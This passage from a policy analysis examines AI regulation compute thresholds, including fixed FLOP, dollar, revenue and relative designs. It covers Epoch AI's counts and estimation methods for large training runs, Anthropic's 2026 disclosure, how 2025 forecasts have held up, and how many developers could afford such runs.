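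New York's final law replaced its compute-cost test for large developers with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The revenue test is easier to apply because companies already calculate their revenue. Cheaper compute will still bring more small developers into the lower tier, but they won't face the heavier duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

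### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. Grok 4's estimated GPU time corresponds to about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If Grok 4's is still the largest known run, the threshold would now be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The table shows how each design responds when compute gets cheaper, starting from September's H100 price. The last row assumes that the leading developer keeps its budget constant and spends all the savings on more compute.

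| Threshold | September price | Half the price | A quarter of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 ($230 million) | 10^26 ($115 million) | 10^26 ($58 million) |
| $100 million | 4.3 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | 10^26 ($230 million) | 10^26 ($115 million) | 1.7 × 10^26 ($100 million) |
| A tenth of the largest run | 3.5 × 10^25 ($81 million) | 7.0 × 10^25 ($81 million) | 1.4 × 10^26 ($81 million) |

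If the leader also doubled its budget each time the price halved, the relative threshold would quadruple at each step. Smaller developers would then fall outside the law unless their spending grew as fast. The rising threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable, and Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a new model could be exempt despite being as capable and dangerous as one the law had covered two years earlier.

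A fixed threshold, by contrast, continues to apply to any new model trained with at least that much compute, but over time it also covers more developers whose models are well behind the frontier. The better design depends on whether the regulator wants to watch the newest capabilities or control known ones wherever they appear.

Relative thresholds are also harder to administer. A developer planning a run can't be sure whether the model will be covered, because another company may complete a larger run first. Leading labs could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, so a regulator would first have to require them to report their training compute.

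## How many developers have crossed the thresholds

By mid-2025, 12 developers had trained a model with about 10^25 FLOP or more, according to public estimates, and only xAI had clearly passed 10^26. Several times as many developers could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. A model can be at the frontier without passing 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some of the most capable, took less than that.

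### The record at 10^25

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models, up to mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Its researchers reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips. They then searched benchmark leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, for models that scored as well as one known to be near or above the threshold. The table groups the results by developer.

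| Developer | Country | Models listed | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | US | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) |
| xAI | US | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Meta | US | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training) |
| Inflection AI | US | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) |
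| Nvidia | US | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Z.ai | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

American developers made 26 of the 33 models and Chinese developers made four. Global AI compute is distributed similarly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that 72% of it has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China.

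Six of the 12 developers are companies founded to build AI, five are large technology companies, and one is an oil company. None is a university or public laboratory. Thirty of the models work mainly with language, and the other three (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video. Epoch AI also looked for models of this size in audio, biology and game-playing and found none.

The number of models depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions of models it has already listed, but it lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately while assuming that both build on something like GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also share a base model, since Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that their pretraining losses are nearly identical. There were therefore probably fewer than 33 separate pretraining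 runs.

Epoch AI found 22 more models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they are above it. If all 22 were above it, the list would have 55 models.

Saudi Aramco, Huawei and Inflection AI are on the list by a narrow margin. None has a model with an estimate above 1.1 × 10^25, and the European Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in developers' own estimates. A calculation from Inflection AI's own statement gave only 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5. Epoch AI raised this to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which the company had reported at 10^25.

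DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, is missing because DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the threshold compute. Reflection AI is a more recent candidate, and its Beam model may have reached 10^25 FLOP if its reinforcement learning counts toward the total. The notifications that developers must send the Commission would settle most of these cases, since developers can work from their own records.

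### Estimating what developers don't disclose

Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those three companies have 19 models on the list, and outsiders know little about how the companies trained them.

Where a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI uses the architecture-based or the hardware-based approach. For many closed language models it can use neither and works backwards from benchmark scores:

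1. It collects the scores of models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. It finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the unknown model.
4. It takes the median of the results across all benchmarks.

This method only works if the unknown model learned about as much per operation as the known ones. Training methods improve, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A developer with still better methods would get the same score from less compute, so the estimate would be too high.

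To test the method, the researchers hid the true training compute of known models and estimated it from the other models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven published estimates were too high. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. The estimate for Qwen2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

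Errors of this size change the number of models more than the number of developers. Seven entries are based only on benchmark scores. If all seven were 2.2 times too high, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would drop to about 7 × 10^24 and GPT-4 Turbo would be almost exactly at the threshold, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still have other models above it. Removing the ten entries that Epoch AI labels speculative would leave 23 models and the same 12 developers.

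Epoch AI doesn't apply its benchmark-based method to reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer. It also can't use benchmarks for video models, so it compared Sora and Veo with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. People preferred the output of Sora and Veo 2, and OpenAI and Google had more chips than they would have needed.

### The few models above 10^26

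xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. The next table lists it with the other early candidates. The hardware figures for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 come from Epoch AI's estimates of their GPU time and assume 40% utilisation of the H100's BF16 peak.

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and xAI's statements |
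| Grok 4 | xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 | 246 million H100-hours |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 1.2–5.6 × 10^26 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 3 to 5.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Assumed to be larger than Claude Sonnet |

The estimates for the two Grok models are too rough to show which took more compute. At 53% utilisation instead of 40%, Grok 4's estimate would match Grok-3's.

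GPT-4.5 is above 10^26 by the hardware estimate but below it by the benchmark estimate. The hardware estimate is probably better, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to compute when a model gains less than usual from its size. But the low end of the hardware estimate would also fall below 10^26 at 30% utilisation.

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is little more than a guess. Epoch AI reasoned that Opus was larger than Sonnet and might have been similar in scale to Grok-3 and GPT-4.5, and that training it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

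xAI has crossed 10^26, OpenAI very likely has, and Anthropic and Google may have. In total, perhaps four or five developers have crossed it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had still taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less. Kaplan, its chief science officer, added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

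"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26, while the larger Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. Nesov had previously estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8, but now thinks it took about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000. The earlier estimate was based partly on Anthropic's prices, but a smaller model that runs less efficiently can have the same price as a larger one that runs well, so prices can't establish how much compute was used in training.

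The disclosure makes the 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4 look doubtful, because a company that kept most of its later models under 10^26 is less likely to have exceeded that threshold a year earlier. It doesn't refute the estimate, since it covers only models released in 2026.

A training cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars" puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a $30 million run would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

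Public counts also leave out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The charts plot loss and capability scores rather than training operations, so they don't show whether any of the three passed 10^26 operations.

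### Why frontier models can stay below 10^26

Reinforcement learning has raised capability a lot without much extra compute, so a model can be near the top in capability without having passed 10^26 FLOP. Many people had assumed that it couldn't, which would be true if capability came mainly from larger pretraining runs. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of test results, while their pretraining loss barely changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

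Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1. It estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o but made a large difference to the results. Adding the two amounts together hides how much the reasoning training contributed. However, the compute used for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it may not stay small.

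Models can sometimes improve without further training. Changing the tools, context and feedback that Z.ai's GLM-5.1 received raised its score on 100 programming tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual report by the investor Nathan Benaich.

The list of models at 10^25 FLOP also includes Inflection-2 and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, though neither Inflection nor Saudi Aramco is among today's leading developers.

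IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. At 10^25, at least a dozen developers would be above the compute threshold, up from a handful, though a revenue test would still exempt the smaller ones from the heavier duties.

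California is also considering broader rules, and the recommendations include baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Two forecasts from 2025

In the spring of 2025, two groups forecast how many models would pass each threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They also forecast that a steady 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run.

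Unlike the totals for fixed thresholds, that last figure hardly depends on chip prices, because cheaper chips also make the largest run larger.

The second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), shows more directly how much hardware matters. It starts with the largest run of each year:

largest run = investment × price-performance × duration.

In the median case, investment (the purchase price of the cluster) grows about threefold a year, price-performance 1.3-fold and training duration 1.13-fold. Their product is 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the 4.6-fold trend that the forecast assumes.

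Epoch AI then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year. It samples each model's training compute from the historical distribution, in which a few models use nearly as much compute as the largest and most use far less, and counts the models that exceed the threshold. Models that share a training run count once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it count as one model.

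| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The conservative case assumes that companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive case, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI lowered its investment figures for the median and aggressive cases after working out that the training runs would need an implausible amount of electricity.

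On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for a little under a fifth of the growth in the largest training run, and investment accounts for about three-quarters. If price-performance had stopped improving in 2025, the largest run in 2030 would be 3.7 times smaller. Because the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, that would delay runs of a given size by only ten months.

When Epoch AI varied one input at a time, hardware efficiency had little effect on the number of models above 10^26, partly because its value is less uncertain than that of some other inputs. Plausible values for hardware efficiency and training duration vary by a factor of 3 to 10, while those for investment in 2030 vary by a factor of about 300. The total number of models and the way compute is spread across them matter more consistently, and basing that spread on an unusual year can change the results by a factor of two.

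### How the forecasts have held up

The median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which is now weeks away. Good estimates place Grok-3 and Grok 4 above that threshold. GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and some of the larger models of 2026 plausibly exceed it too, but including them would bring the total closer to the conservative forecast of 10 than to 30.

Part of the shortfall may be a measurement problem. The forecast covers only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. If OpenAI and Google trained many models above 10^26 FLOP without giving any details, the forecast could look too high even if it correctly predicted the number of runs.

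Anthropic's statement is evidence that much of the shortfall is real. Anthropic, a leading developer, had the money for runs above 10^26 but usually did without them. The forecast left out algorithmic progress because Epoch AI saw little evidence on how it would affect investment. Better methods could have raised investment by making each run more valuable, but at Anthropic they seem to have made larger runs less necessary.

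The largest runs have also grown more slowly than expected. If they had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, the largest would now use about 7 × 10^27 FLOP and cost roughly $17 billion at September's H100 rental price, far more than any known run.

Slow progress in hardware can't explain this. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than the forecast 30%, although part of that gain was in low-precision formats. Compute rental prices rose in 2026, but the rise was small compared with the more than tenfold gap in the largest run.

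The shortfall could shrink quickly. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company postponed to January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 is easier to meet. From the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-2025, the list grew by about 14 models a year. Reaching 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year after that, and reaching 306 would take almost 80. For 10^26, reaching the low end of 45 would take about 20 new models in each of the next two years, a sharp increase.

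Their figure of 14 to 16 models a year near the largest run fits the early data. In the first half of 2025, five models on Epoch AI's list had estimated training compute within a factor of ten of Grok-3's, and another five released in those months have no numerical estimate, so the total for the half-year is between 5 and 10. Epoch AI's own median forecast implies only about seven for all of 2026, perhaps because it counts only notable models with known training compute.

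### How many developers could pay

Thousands of companies could spend the $23 million that 10^25 FLOP costs to rent, but most have neither the staff to train a large model nor a use for one. A more informative count would include only organisations that already train models, or easily could, and that can afford the research around such a run as well as the run itself.

The table's budgets for the first two groups are based on the ratios between research compute and final-run compute that Denain and Wu found at three companies.

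| Group | Research compute per year | Estimated number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Could pay for 10^25 FLOP | $100–240 million | 20–60 |
| Could pay for 10^26 FLOP | $1.0–2.4 billion | 8–20 |
| Compete at the frontier | Several billion dollars | 3–5 |

The estimate for 10^25 starts with the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, which have already crossed that threshold, though not all of them would do so again. It adds seven others. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, Reflection AI used about 10 million GPU-hours on Beam, and Microsoft and Amazon own enormous numbers of chips. Alibaba came close to the threshold with Qwen2.5 72B in 2024, and DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, train similarly ambitious models. The upper end of 60 assumes that for each of these 19 developers there are two less visible organisations with similar means, such as state-backed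 laboratories, large internet companies and well-funded start-ups. This is a judgement, and the true number could be outside the range.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia clearly have the money and the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run. ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei probably have the money but face export controls, and Saudi Aramco could also afford such a run. The upper estimate of 20 developers includes eight more, which could be other large technology companies or start-ups with a rich sponsor.

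The supply of chips gives a rough check. Epoch AI's estimates leave roughly 8 million H100-equivalents outside the five leading labs. If 2% to 5% of these went to training new general-purpose models, that would be 160,000 to 400,000. A developer with one final run of 10^25 FLOP a year needs the equivalent of 3,500 to 8,300 H100s all year, including its experiments, so these chips would support about 20 to 110 such developers. If they went to runs of 10^26 FLOP instead, they would support 2 to 11 developers besides the five leading labs. Both results overlap with the estimates based on names, but they depend heavily on the assumed 2% to 5%.

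The *State of AI Report 2026* describes a contest at the frontier between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to PyTorchKR's summary. xAI and Meta have comparable amounts of compute, which brings the count to five. Competing at this level requires a budget for all of a developer's compute and infrastructure, not just for individual training runs. Each of Anthropic's runs below 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than $230 million at September's H100 rental price, but its bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in a single quarter.

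Being able to afford a run of 10^26 FLOP doesn't give a developer Anthropic's methods either. Nesov assumes that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that advances since then have cut the compute needed for a similar model to a third. If so, a developer that knew those advances could now train one with about 10^26 FLOP. Otherwise it would need about three times as much, or more if its methods were also behind those Anthropic used for Fable.

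### Why some that could pay don't train

For many companies, adapting an existing model is far cheaper. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on Llama 3.1 405B. At September's H100 rental prices, the compute for the model's preference tuning would cost roughly $1,200, not counting data, staff or other stages of the work.

A new model also has to earn back its cost quickly. The *State of AI Report 2026* finds that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to 92% a year. At that rate, a company that spends a year catching up with today's models will have to sell its model at a small fraction of today's prices, unless it has customers who can't or won't use a competitor's.

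Companies that own chips can also rent them to the leading labs, as Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX do. An owner that instead uses 3,250 H100s for 90 days to train its own model gives up about $23 million in rent and may find no buyers for the model.

The law could also discourage some large runs. Brookings reports a concern that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations to avoid California's rules. Anthropic probably doesn't have this motive, since it has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. A developer with revenue approaching $500 million might, because a run slightly above 10^26 could bring it under the heavier duties once its revenue passes that amount.
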